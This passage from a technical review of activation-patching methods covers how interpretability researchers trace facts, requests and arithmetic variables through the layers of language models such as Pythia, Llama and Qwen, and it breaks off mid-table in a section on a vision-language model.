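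The search for a second path drops the requirement that the path end by the layer where freezing first works. The paths it finds are longer and deeper, ending on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. In about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also works with the late part of the other.

In another test, Hochman and colleagues took the entity's state from the end of the shorter path and fed it to all later layers, while every earlier layer received the entity from the other prompt. This failed to bring back the answer for 44.5% of the facts in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. For those facts, later tokens also need what they read from the entity at earlier layers, so a residual map would show incomplete recovery even at the best layer.

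### Why redundancy separates tracing from editing

If several sets of layers can produce the same answer, tracing and editing measure different things. Whether a patch restores the answer depends on what the layers wrote in the clean run. An edit works at any layer where later layers can turn the edited state into the new answer, and if they can do this in many ways, edits can work at many layers.

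The second path could bring the old answer back after an edit, but ROME avoids this by running the rest of the model while it searches for the new vector. The vector it finds already outweighs whatever the later layers add, by any route.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds because it changes the entity at a stage the computation has to pass through, even if the fact isn't stored there. They didn't edit any facts, so this is still a hypothesis. A direct test would edit the same fact at layers on and off its path and compare the results.

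The model can use the second paths when an experimenter forces it to, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether it uses them in an ordinary run or whether they are leftovers from training. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the entity's latest state instead of one from another prompt, the second paths in Llama ended almost four layers later, at layer 17.73 on average. The shorter paths hardly changed, so the finding that a fact needs several layers is more secure than the findings about the second paths.

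### What is left of the inference

The evidence best supports the maps' choice of token. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best at the last subject token, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the same for two diffusion models, using a method that edits several layers and 500 facts at once. Edits at the first subject token were still strong, but edits at tokens after the subject were much weaker. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing pointed to the right token on average, though they note that comparing results fact by fact would give better evidence.

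The rough range of layers also survives as an average. Tracing, editing and the freezing experiments all point to the early and middle layers.

The claim that an individual fact is stored at a particular layer is much harder to defend. Hase and colleagues found many facts whose tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 of GPT-J, outside the range that editing methods use, and the distribution of peaks changed with the size of the tracing window. The peak can also move with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring and editing facts, traced "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third version. For the Space Needle, the peak moved from layer 18 to 14. These are only five prompts, but the place where a fact is stored shouldn't change when the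 prompt is reworded.

Testing edits directly is a safer way to choose where to edit than relying on the map. In the diffusion models, the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced site but did not match it exactly, so the researchers chose the layers for each model by trying the edits.

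## Answering from a text: patching only the last token

When a model answers a question about a text, it has to use the question to find the answer in the prompt, whereas in factual recall the answer comes from the model's weights. The information that determines the answer has to reach the last token, so patching only that token at each layer can show the order in which the question and the answer arrive there.

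The experimenter copies only the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. This takes one run per layer, regardless of prompt length. Only the two last tokens have to correspond, so the prompts can differ in length and wording. However, the sweep doesn't show which earlier tokens held the information before it moved to the last one.

### Three possible answers

Suppose the source prompt tells a story about Christopher, a vet in Valencia, and asks for the city. The target prompt tells a story about Alice, a carpenter in Cusco, and asks for the main character's name. Both end with the words "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. Patching can combine the two questions and the two stories in four ways:

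| Answer | Question from | Story from |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | target | target |
| Valencia | source | source |
| Cusco | source | target |
| Christopher | target | source |

"Cusco" is the interesting answer because it is correct for neither prompt. If the patched model gives it, the last token's state must have carried over the source prompt's question but not its answer.

Variengien and Winsor ran this experiment on 18 open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, in *Look Before You Leap*, which they first posted in 2023 and published at ICLR in 2025. They describe each prompt as a context $C$ and a request $R$, with the subscript 1 for the source and 2 for the target. The target's answer is $R_2(C_2)$, the source's answer is $R_1(C_1)$, and the mixed answer is $R_1(C_2)$. They did not score $R_2(C_1)$, the "Christopher" case.

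The prompts come from ORION, a collection of 15 datasets that they built for this purpose. It covers question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding (keeping track of which value belongs to which item), pattern completion and code. Within a dataset, every request must have an answer in every context, because otherwise some pairs would have no mixed answer. Meng and colleagues' dataset of facts, CounterFact, doesn't meet this condition because, for example, a person has no capital city.

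Variengien and Winsor divide the probability of each of the three answers by the model's average probability for the right answer on unpatched prompts. A normalised probability of 1 for the mixed answer means that the patched model gives it as much probability as the unpatched model gives the right answer on average. They also normalise accuracy so that 0 is the accuracy of answering a random question about the story and 1 is the model's usual accuracy. Each result is an average over 100 patches between randomly chosen prompts.

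### The sweep in Pythia-2.8b

Pythia-2.8b has 32 layers. On the version of the task in which every prompt ends with the same words, the sweep gives three regions:

| Patched layer | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Before 13 | target's own ("Alice"), with a normalised probability of 1 |
| 15 to 16 | mixed ("Cusco"), with a normalised accuracy of 1 |
| After 27 | source's own ("Valencia"), with a normalised probability above 0.8 |

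When both prompts end in the same token, patching at the embedding always gives the target's answer and patching after the last layer always gives the source's, so the finding is what happens in the middle layers. If the model retrieved the answer in the same layers in which the question reached the last token, the output could change directly from "Alice" to "Valencia".

The mixed answer's normalised accuracy rises from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think it unlikely that the model processes the question in a single layer. They suggest that most of the processing happens earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last token. The sweep can't confirm this because it never patches those tokens.

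They summarise each sweep with three boundary layers:

- $L_1$ is the last layer at which the target's own answer keeps a normalised probability above 80%. In Pythia-2.8b it is layer 13.
- $L_2$ is the layer at which the mixed answer is most probable, here layer 16.
- $L_3$ is the first layer at which the source's own answer has a normalised probability above 80%, here layer 27.

The paper's definitions of $L_1$ and $L_3$ have the two answers swapped, which contradicts its results and figure. Variengien and Winsor call the 80% threshold arbitrary. A different threshold would move $L_1$ and $L_3$ somewhat, but not $L_2$.

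### What a single recovery number would hide

Recovery compares only two answers, the source's and the target's. To see what it would make of the middle layers, suppose that the answer the model gives always has a logit of 10 and every other candidate has a logit of 5. Take the logit of "Valencia" minus the logit of "Alice" as the score, which is −5 in the target run and 5 in the source run. Recovery is then as follows:

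| Answer after the patch | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | −5 | 0 |
| "Cusco" | 0 | 0.5 |
| An unrelated word | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Alice" for half the pairs, "Valencia" for the other half | 0 on average | 0.5 |
| "Valencia" | 5 | 1 |

A recovery of 0.5 could mean that the patch carried over a complete question, that it broke the model, or that it worked on half of the prompts. Scoring "Cusco" separately distinguishes these cases. Tracking the probability of only one answer would also be misleading. The probability of "Valencia" would suggest that little happens until the late layers, while the probability of "Alice" would drop around layer 15 and stay low, showing no later change.

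Some studies check for the unrelated word explicitly. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), on conflicts between a model's context and its memory, measures how often the model gives the answer from memory after an intervention. It also reports a "neither" rate, because a drop in answers from memory could mean that the model switched to the answer in the context or that it now gives neither. When the researchers copied states from later layers into earlier ones, the "neither" rate stayed near 0 until the last layer in Qwen and Gemma models but began to climb around layer 30 in Ministral.

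*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that forbid a certain word. It patches one position with states from a run without the instruction and records the change in the forbidden word's probability. Patches in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. In later layers, patching raised it by up to 0.38 (at layer 27) when the model had obeyed the instruction, but lowered it by up to 0.15 (at layer 24) when the model had not. Averaging over both groups would have cancelled part of the effect. Patching only attention outputs changed the probability by at most 0.10, so no single layer's attention output accounts for the result.

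In translation, scoring more answers again reveals a middle stage. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, modelled their sweep on that of Variengien and Winsor. In one of their examples, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. They scored all four combinations of word and output language in Llama 2 7B, with 200 prompt pairs:

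| Patched layer | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language therefore reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the word to translate does. Scoring only the two correct answers would have made the middle stage look like a failure to produce either one.

The fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, never appeared in this sweep. Patching the last token could produce it only if the word reached that token before the output language did. Dumas and colleagues obtained it by instead patching the last token of the word to be translated, at a starting layer and every later one, as long as the starting layer was no later than 15.

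Their sweep did not settle whether the model represents "book" separately from any language. To test this, they averaged the states for "book" from prompts in five input languages and patched in the average. The probability of the Chinese word for "book" went up, which would be surprising if each state were tied to its own language. Feucht and colleagues use residual patching to track several variables at once in arithmetic with weekdays and months.

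### Other models and tasks

Variengien and Winsor repeated the sweep for all 106 model-task pairs in which the model's accuracy was above 70%. In 98 of them, the probability of the mixed answer was at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. Every model showed the effect on at least one task.

This figure uses the best layer for each pair, which can only raise the score. For question answering, though, the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular layer, because the mixed answer stayed above 80% in every model across a span of layers at roughly 40% to 80% of the model's depth. The span was the same in the Falcon models with and without instruction tuning.

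The best layer for the mixed answer was similar across most tasks within a model, but came earlier for pattern completion, where the request is just a string to copy. Llama 2 70B was an exception, with the best layers for all tasks between 39 and 43 out of 80. Variengien and Winsor don't know whether its size or architecture is the cause. In Falcon 40B, the boundary layers are spread out.

The failures occurred in the larger models on pattern completion, also called induction. A prompt in this task lists random strings in pairs, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", and then repeats the first half of one pair, which the model should complete with the second half. To do this, the model must copy the repeated string to the last token and look up what followed it earlier. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models have enough heads to do both steps several times in overlapping layers. If so, there would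 be no layer where the last token held the source prompt's string but not yet its answer. They didn't test this explanation.

Factual recall fits the general pattern. In "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", ORION treats the person as the context and the relation ("on which continent did … live") as the request. Patching the last token in the middle layers transfers the relation but keeps the person from the target prompt. This is consistent with Geva and colleagues' 2023 account, in which the relation reaches the last token in early layers and later layers extract the answer from the subject's token.

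Variengien and Winsor also compared the models with a simple algorithm that processes the request, then applies it to the context. They patched at $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ and checked how often the output matched the algorithm's prediction. After normalisation, agreement was above 85% in 91 of the 106 pairs. However, two of the three predictions are almost guaranteed by the method, because $L_1$ and $L_3$ are defined as layers where the target's and the source's own answers are highly probable, so the evidence for the algorithm comes from the prediction at $L_2$.

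### What the patched state contains

The mixed answer shows that the patched state determines which piece of information the model retrieves, but not how the state specifies it. The state could represent "find the city", or it could point to a place in the text where cities usually appear, much like the position signal in the John and Mary task.

Variengien and Winsor tested this with prompts in different formats, some with the question before the story and others with the question after it. The patch still worked when the source and target had different formats. Putting the question first moves the whole story to later positions, so the state can't just contain a fixed token position. They conclude that the state represents the meaning of the question and not the surface form of the prompt.

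In the first version of their paper, Variengien and Winsor (2023) say the patch enforces a division of labour. The layers below the patch process the source's question without access to the target's story, and the layers above it read the target's story without access to the source's question. But the target's own question is still in the prompt, so the later layers could read it and behave abnormally.

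To check for this, they built a reference prompt for each pair, combining the target's story with the source's question in ordinary text. On Pythia-2.8b, the source asked for the character's name and the target asked for the season. After a patch at layer 16, the model gave the name an average probability of 0.69, compared with 0.85 on ordinary prompts that asked for the name, and gave the season almost none.

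They then compared the later attention heads and MLPs in the patched run with those in the reference run. Heads attended to the right name about 7% less, and their direct contribution to its logit was about 11% smaller. The MLPs' contribution was about 5% larger. The later layers therefore work much as they would on a natural prompt with the same question, though only 57% of the most important components were the same in both runs.

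In another test, Variengien and Winsor gave every attention head its attention weights over the story from the reference run, but did not patch the last token's residual stream. The average probability was then only 0.14 for the name and 0.06 for the season. The MLPs contributed about 26% less to the name's logit than in the reference run. The researchers speculate that the last token's state still contains the target's question, which lets the later MLPs suppress an answer that doesn't match it. Patching the residual stream overwrites that question too.

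Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found that a smaller intervention can also transfer a request. They asked Llama-70B to pick out, say, the fruit or the vehicle from a list. From a source prompt to a target prompt, they copied only the query vectors of a small set of attention heads at the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon after it. In 86.3% of cases, the model picked the item in the target's list that matched the source's request. The same heads worked almost as well for picking out a person by profession (83.6%) but failed for words that rhyme (4.1%).

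The two results are less contradictory than they look. Sen Sharma and colleagues count a patch as a success if the right item scores higher than the other items in the list. By a similar criterion, an intervention that gives the name 0.14 and the season 0.06 would count as a success. Sen Sharma and colleagues also chose the heads by optimisation, while Variengien and Winsor fixed the weights of all heads.

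Sen Sharma and colleagues found that replacing the queries had little effect when the question came before the list. Their explanation is that the model can then mark matching items as it reads them, so the last token only has to find the marks. Variengien and Winsor's patch worked across both orders. This may be because the whole state carries the request in more forms than the queries of a few heads do, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

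Although the division into layers is clean, the components involved also vary a lot between prompts. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor listed the components that contributed more than 3% of the total direct effect on each prompt. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of them. Repeating the measurement on identical prompts gave an overlap of 73% to 83%, so measurement noise explains only part of the difference. Some heads contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as "Cusco". A component patch averaged over many stories could easily miss such heads, whereas the residual sweep includes whatever they write.

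Variengien and Winsor used the patch to counter distracting text in the story. In Pythia-12b, a Russian sentence naming another city, repeated seven times, cut accuracy on "What is the city of the story?" to 15.5%. Patching in the last token's state at $L_2$ from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5%. With a different distractor in Pythia-410m, the patch raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5%. It hardly changed accuracy on stories without distractors. These results suggest that the distractors worked mainly by changing the request at the last token. However, the experiment covered only one question and would not catch errors in how the model reads the story.

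### Text or memory: comparing the sweep with attention patches

In the tasks so far, the question determines what the model should retrieve from a text. Minder and colleagues studied a task in which the model must also follow an instruction to use the text or ignore it. Their prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", an instruction and a question. The right answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "London" if the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and "Paris" if it is "Ignore the context". After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, it answered correctly under both instructions for about 90% of test questions.

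They then patched the last token between three kinds of prompt pairs. In an early experiment they replaced the whole hidden state, and in their main experiments they replaced only attention outputs, in several layers at once:

| What differs between the prompts | Residual sweep | Attention-output patches |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | switches after layer 16 | layers 12 to 16 |
| The question, answered from memory | answer arrives mainly after layer 18, fully after layer 24 | mainly layers 13 to 18, plus layer 24 |
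| The statement, answered from the text | answer arrives mainly between layers 24 and 28 | layer 24 and later layers are enough, and layer 24 is essential |

Minder and colleagues write that the residual sweep reveals only "the latest layer at which the intervention is successful", giving layer 16 for the instruction as an example. Patches above layer 16 should also change the answer, because the later states already contain the result. Layer 16 is therefore better understood as the point at which the instruction has fully reached the last token.

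The sweep can't show where this transfer begins. If the experimenter patches the state after layer 14, for example, attention in layers 15 and 16 still reads the target's instruction from the earlier tokens and writes it into the patched state. The patch works reliably only after the last layer that reads the instruction. Replacing attention outputs in a range of layers avoids this problem, because the experimenter can keep the end of the range fixed and move the start to later layers until the patch stops working.

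In their search, Minder and colleagues replaced the attention outputs from layer 0 upwards until the source's answer reached a probability of at least 0.88 at some layer. Then they dropped the earliest layers one by one as long as this held. To read the answer at each layer, they used a Patchscope, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that gets the model to name the token the state represents. The number of runs in this search is proportional to the number of layers, whereas testing every possible set of layers would take $2^{32}$ runs.

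The exact range is less certain than the table suggests. The main text gives layers 12 to 16, but the appendix on the residual sweep gives 13 to 16. Minder and colleagues also report that different sets of layers can produce the same effect.

The methods also differ at layer 24. In one example, both prompts say "Ignore the context", but the source asks for the capital of France and the target for the capital of Italy. When Minder and colleagues replaced the attention outputs in the middle layers, the probability of "Paris" was high between layers 17 and 23, then fell. The search therefore also replaces the attention output of any later layer where the probability drops by more than 0.05. Here it added only layer 24, and "Paris" then remained the answer through the final layer.

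In the unmodified part of the patched run, layer 24 thus works against the source's answer. The residual sweep shows only that the transfer is complete after layer 24. The result would be the same whether layer 24 added the last part of "Paris" or wrote a competing answer over it, because a patch after layer 24 replaces the layer's output in either case. For the same reason, the residual map doesn't show the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Minder and colleagues suggest that layer 24 loads the answer from the text or from memory depending on the instruction, which would also explain why neither answer could be transferred without it.

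They also tested whether the MLPs at the last token produce the answer from memory. Replacing the MLP outputs in all layers gave the source's answer a probability of at most 54%, measured at layer 27. Replacing the attention outputs in just seven layers gave 86% at the same layer. This agrees with the view that earlier tokens look up the fact and attention brings it to the last token, although the MLPs there still have some effect.

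The prompt pairs that differ only in the instruction have a limitation that three-way scoring would remove. The text and the question are the same in both prompts, so applying the source's instruction to the target's text gives "Paris", which is also the source's own answer. A successful patch at layer 16 therefore can't show whether the state contains "ignore the context" or already contains "Paris". A pair with different texts and questions would separate the two:

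| Prompt | Text | Instruction | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The capital of France is London | Ignore the context | Capital of France? | Paris |
| Target | The capital of Italy is Madrid | Only listen to the context | Capital of Italy? | Madrid |
| Source's instruction with the target's text and question | The capital of Italy is Madrid | Ignore the context | Capital of Italy? | Rome |

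If the patched model answered "Rome", the state would have carried only the instruction. Minder and colleagues didn't use such pairs, but they have two other pieces of evidence that the state carries only the instruction. One is that when they transferred the instruction to use the text, the Patchscope gave the answer from the text a low probability until after layer 24, long after the instruction had arrived.

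They also searched the state after layer 16 for a single direction that encodes the choice between text and memory. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction to 6 for "use the text" or −6 for "use memory". The fine-tuned model then answered correctly under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the written instruction. They used the same two values for every question, so the values can't have contained any of the answers. The direction also worked in the original instruction-tuned model, which had not been trained on this task, for 73% of questions.

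## Weekday and month arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B: following three variables

To answer a question such as "What day is two days after Monday?", the model has to combine a starting day and a number. Feucht and colleagues used residual patches to follow the starting day, the number and the answer through Llama-3.1-8B. They patched the tokens inside the question as well as the last token, so their maps show where each piece of information starts and when it moves. They ran the same experiment on months and on hours of a 24-hour clock.

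### One set of pairs, three maps

Suppose the source prompt asks for two days after Monday and the target prompt asks for three days after Friday. Patching one hidden state can lead to four sensible answers:

| Answer after the patch | Starting day from | Number from |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | target (Friday) | target (three) |
| Sunday | target (Friday) | source (two) |
| Thursday | source (Monday) | target (three) |
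| Wednesday | source (Monday) | source (two) |

An answer of "Monday" means that the patch changed nothing. Feucht and colleagues checked the same patched runs against each of the other three answers, which gives three maps. The map for the number shows how often each patch leads to the mixed answer "Sunday", the map for the starting day shows how often it leads to "Thursday", and the map for the answer shows how often it leads to "Wednesday".

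The researchers drew 4,096 random pairs per task from the questions the model answers correctly. The weekday task has 98 questions (each of the seven days combined with each number from one to fourteen), and the model gets 71.4% of them right, so all the weekday pairs come from just 70 questions.

The maps can separate the variables only if the predicted answers differ. In the paper's example, the source is "two days after Monday" and the target is "five days after Thursday". Patching in the number should give Saturday, two days after Thursday, but patching in the starting day should also give Saturday, five days after Monday. That pair can't show which of the two the patch carried. With only seven possible answers, any two predictions coincide in about one random pair in seven, so a weekday patch that does nothing should still score about 14% on each map. The equivalent scores are about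 8% for months and 4% for hours.

### The number moves first

The number reaches the last token at layer 15. For weekdays, patching the last token at that layer gives the mixed answer 81% of the time. The starting day stays at its own token for longer, and patching that token stops working after layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, patching the last token gives the source's own answer. Months and hours follow the same order.

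The 81% rate is probably close to the best the model can do, because it may get the mixed question wrong even though it answers both questions in the pair correctly. Counting Monday as 1, the model answers 95% of weekday questions correctly when the day and the number add up to at most 7, 88% when they add up to between 8 and 14, and only 25% above that. Applying these rates to random pairs suggests that the unpatched model would answer about 80% of the mixed questions correctly.

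The layer that moves the starting day is less certain. Feucht and colleagues suggest that a head in layer 18 copies it to the last token. In an earlier study of similar questions in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) place the copying at layers 15 to 17. Both could be right if several layers read the token in turn, so that the effect of patching it fades in steps.

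### Computing the answer or copying it

The map for the answer doesn't show where the model computes the answer. The model could compute "Wednesday" at an earlier token and copy it to the last token, or it could bring the day and the number to the last token and combine them there.

Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama-3.1-8B combines the number and the starting day at the last token, because patching that token at layer 15 changes the number but not the starting day. The architecture makes this argument quite strong, since no token comes after the last one and so no other token can attend to what the patch puts there. If the source prompt contains "two", the target prompt contains "Friday", and the patched model answers "Sunday", it must have combined them at the last token, in a layer after the patch.

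The success rate is also evidence against a second route through an earlier token. If the model had computed the target's own answer, "Monday", somewhere in the question, attention would copy it to the last token in the patched run too, where it would compete with "Sunday". But the patched model gives the mixed answer about as often as we would expect the model to answer the mixed question correctly when asked directly, so this competition can't matter much.

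But the result doesn't show which component combines the number with the starting day. An MLP could do it. Attention could too, in principle, if the number determined which heads read the starting day and each head shifted the day by a different amount.

### Why the starting day never appears alone

At the last token, the patch never gives "Thursday", the answer that combines the source's starting day with the target's number. The reason is the order of arrival:

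| Patched layer | What the last token holds from the source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 | neither the day nor the number | Monday |
| 15 to about 17 | the number | Sunday |
| From about 18 | the number and the day, or their sum | Wednesday |

Getting "Thursday" requires a state that contains the source's day but not its number. No layer has such a state, because the number always arrives before the day. For the same reason, the translation sweep never produced "book" in Chinese. A source prompt with the same number as the target doesn't help either, because combining the source's day with the target's number then gives the source's own answer.

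The map for the answer has the same limit as the maps for the two toy models that look up a capital. It shows when the second piece of information has reached the last token, but the model could do the addition later.

### Patching part of a state, before and after each sublayer

To separate the starting day from the number, Feucht and colleagues replaced only part of the last token's state. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part to replace. The patched state is

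$$h = h_{\text{target}} + R R^{\top}\left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}\right),$$

where $R$ is a matrix with 4,096 rows, one for each entry of the hidden state, and $k$ columns, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The patch gives the state its source value along these $k$ directions and keeps the target value along all the others. With $k$ = 4,096 it would be an ordinary residual patch, but here $k$ was at most 8 for weekdays and months and at most 16 for hours and plain addition ("a+b=").

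The procedure for one variable is:

1. Choose a point in the model, for example the last token after the attention sublayer of layer 18.
2. Start with a matrix $R$ and patch along its columns, using 3,584 of the pairs.
3. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the patched model tends to give the predicted answer, such as "Thursday" for the starting day.
4. Measure how often it does so on the other 512 pairs.

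They repeated this for each variable, after attention and after the MLP in all 32 layers, and for each value of $k$. For weekdays that comes to 1,536 trained matrices. At layer 18, the best ones gave the predicted answer at these rates:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Number, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
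| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just before the layer 18 MLP, the experimenter can change the day or the number separately. Just after it, this no longer works, and the rate for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points. The directions for the answer start to work at the same point. Feucht and colleagues conclude that this MLP does an important part of the computation. They describe the inputs as "consumed", but the starting month may still be in the state, and a patch after the MLP may come too late to change the sum.

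This experiment adds to the maps by isolating the starting day at the last token, which a whole-state patch couldn't do, and by narrowing the change to one sublayer. The second result depends on patching only a few directions. Replacing the entire state just before the MLP would also give the source's answer, because that state already contains both the day and the number.

Engels and colleagues had also pointed to MLPs, after patching the output of every attention and MLP sublayer at every token on 40 pairs per task. The important components were MLPs at the day and number tokens, attention that copies information to the last token, and MLPs at the last token. Engels and colleagues set the few negative average effects to zero, so their maps can't show components that work against the right answer.

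To check that attention wasn't doing the arithmetic, they took the ten most important heads at the last token and tried to predict each head's output from the starting day and the number separately. If a head computed the sum, adding the answer as a predictor should improve the prediction. Before layer 25, it helped very little. This supports the view that MLPs compute the sum, but the evidence comes from similar models and different prompts.

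### How far to trust a learned part

Patching a learned direction can have an effect that patching the whole state doesn't have. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a small example in which the hidden state changes by (1, 0) between two prompts and the score is the sum of the state's two entries. Replacing the whole state raises the score by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the score by 1.21. The extra effect comes from changing the second entry, which is the same in both prompts.

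DAS tends to find such directions when its training rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single DAS directions in six models with up to a billion parameters, using cross-entropy loss as Feucht and colleagues did. At 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position, patching the learned direction moved the output significantly further than patching the whole state. At 4,300 of them, the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, most of the excess disappeared.

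They recommend always reporting the whole-state patch at the same place alongside the learned patch. This comparison isn't possible for the starting day, because patching the whole state also transfers the number. It is possible for the number at layer 15, where the whole-state patch scores 81%.

The high rates in the table are also a reason for caution. By the estimate above, the unpatched model would answer only about 80% of the mixed weekday questions correctly, but the learned patches reach more than 98%. The patches probably produce some answers the model wouldn't have found by itself. The test pairs are also new combinations of the same 70 questions, so the rates don't show that the directions work on unseen questions.

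Patching along one direction can also produce the illusion described in connection with editing, where the patch creates a signal in a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* suggests checking for this by removing the part of the direction that later layers can't read. If the patch works as well without that part, the illusion is unlikely.

The location at layer 18 is more reliable than the rates. Feucht and colleagues used the same training method before and after the MLP, so a bias towards large effects doesn't easily explain why patching the starting month stops working within a single sublayer. They also found the change at the same MLP in four separately trained tasks.

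### The state after layer 18 contains a sum

The strongest evidence about what the state encodes comes from patches between tasks, because DAS was not trained to produce their results. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer directions of two tasks and patched along all of them after layer 18, from "What month is six months after August?" into a plain addition prompt. The model output 14, the sum of 6 and 8. If the state had encoded "February", the model might have output a month or the number 2.

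Across all month questions, the patched model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The patch never made a month more likely. The patched model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. Even when the model had originally answered the month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed later, when converting the sum to a month.

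The patch also works in reverse, so copying the state from "6+8=" into a month question makes the model answer "February". For months, this succeeds about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching, and for weekdays and hours the best success rate is at least 40%.

The "answer" on the residual map at layer 18 is therefore an intermediate result, which later layers turn into "February". This also explains why two other studies place the answer in later layers. Engels and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the answer to month questions takes shape at the last token around layers 20 to 25. Feucht and colleagues could find the answer's position on the circle of days or months at that token only from layers 22 to 25. Both results fit a model that adds at layer 18 and translates the sum afterwards.

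Weekdays fit this account least well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday states into addition prompts, the sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. In another experiment, they set the sum directly by changing the directions that encode its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. This worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They say they have no good explanation for this.

The two ways of counting may agree. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit of a number, so setting the sum to 0 is the same as setting it to 10. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11 and Friday is 16, whose last digits are 0, 1 and 6, the order that worked in the second experiment. This doesn't explain why the model would count from 5.

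### From one MLP to 28 neurons

Each neuron in the MLP of layer 18 adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's vector lies within the directions that DAS had found for the answer. For addition, 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of the MLP, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. All the neurons that passed this threshold for weekdays, months and hours were among these 28, except one for hours.

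The researchers then switched off different parts of this MLP. The table shows the model's accuracy for numbers within one cycle (up to seven days, twelve months or 24 hours) and for sums of two numbers up to 100.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons left on in this MLP | The 28 neurons switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
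| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These results don't depend on a learned patch, although DAS helped to choose the neurons. The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the tasks. The model also has other ways of answering, because accuracy without these neurons stays well above chance. Switching them off also lowers accuracy with other wordings, for example from 95% to 50% with "Today is Monday. In two days, what day will it be?"

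In this kind of MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, at least for hours, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the number, so multiplying them combines the two inputs. One neuron's first reading is active if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is active if the number leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only if both are true, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

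Each group of neurons computes the remainder of the sum for a different divisor (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). For 6 + 8, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4, and the larger divisors distinguish 14 from 4. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even sums, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

How the remainders produce the final answer is less clear. To steer the answer by changing them, the researchers had to make the signals ten times as strong as in an ordinary run. Even then, steering mostly failed on some individual prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The study also doesn't trace how the layers after layer 18 turn a sum such as 14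 into "February".

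## Cases in which no single token carries the answer

In the weekday questions, each piece of information faded from one column of the map and appeared in another within a few layers. Other maps have layers where patching any single hidden state leaves the answer unchanged, or where patching the best one changes it only some of the time. Several tokens may share the information there, or the model may still be writing it at one token while already copying it to others. Patching one state at a time can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have patched groups of tokens or components together.

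### Finding a letter in an image

Gandikota and colleagues studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images and text, and patched only its language part, which has 36 layers. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a different shape with a capital letter inside it. The text asks, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" and ends with "Answer:", so the colon is the last token and the model's next token is the letter.

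The source and target questions differ only in the name of the shape, which is a single token. The images differ too. Both show the same four shapes, but in a different order and with different letters. This pair follows the study's rules:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image, question about the star | heart, A | circle, B | star, C | square, E |
| Target image, question about the heart | square, F | heart, G | circle, H | star, M |

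Without a patch, the target run answers "G". Each kind of information that a patch could carry over leads to a different letter, which extends the three-way scoring of the story questions to five answers:

| Answer | What the patch carried over |
|---|---|
| G | nothing |
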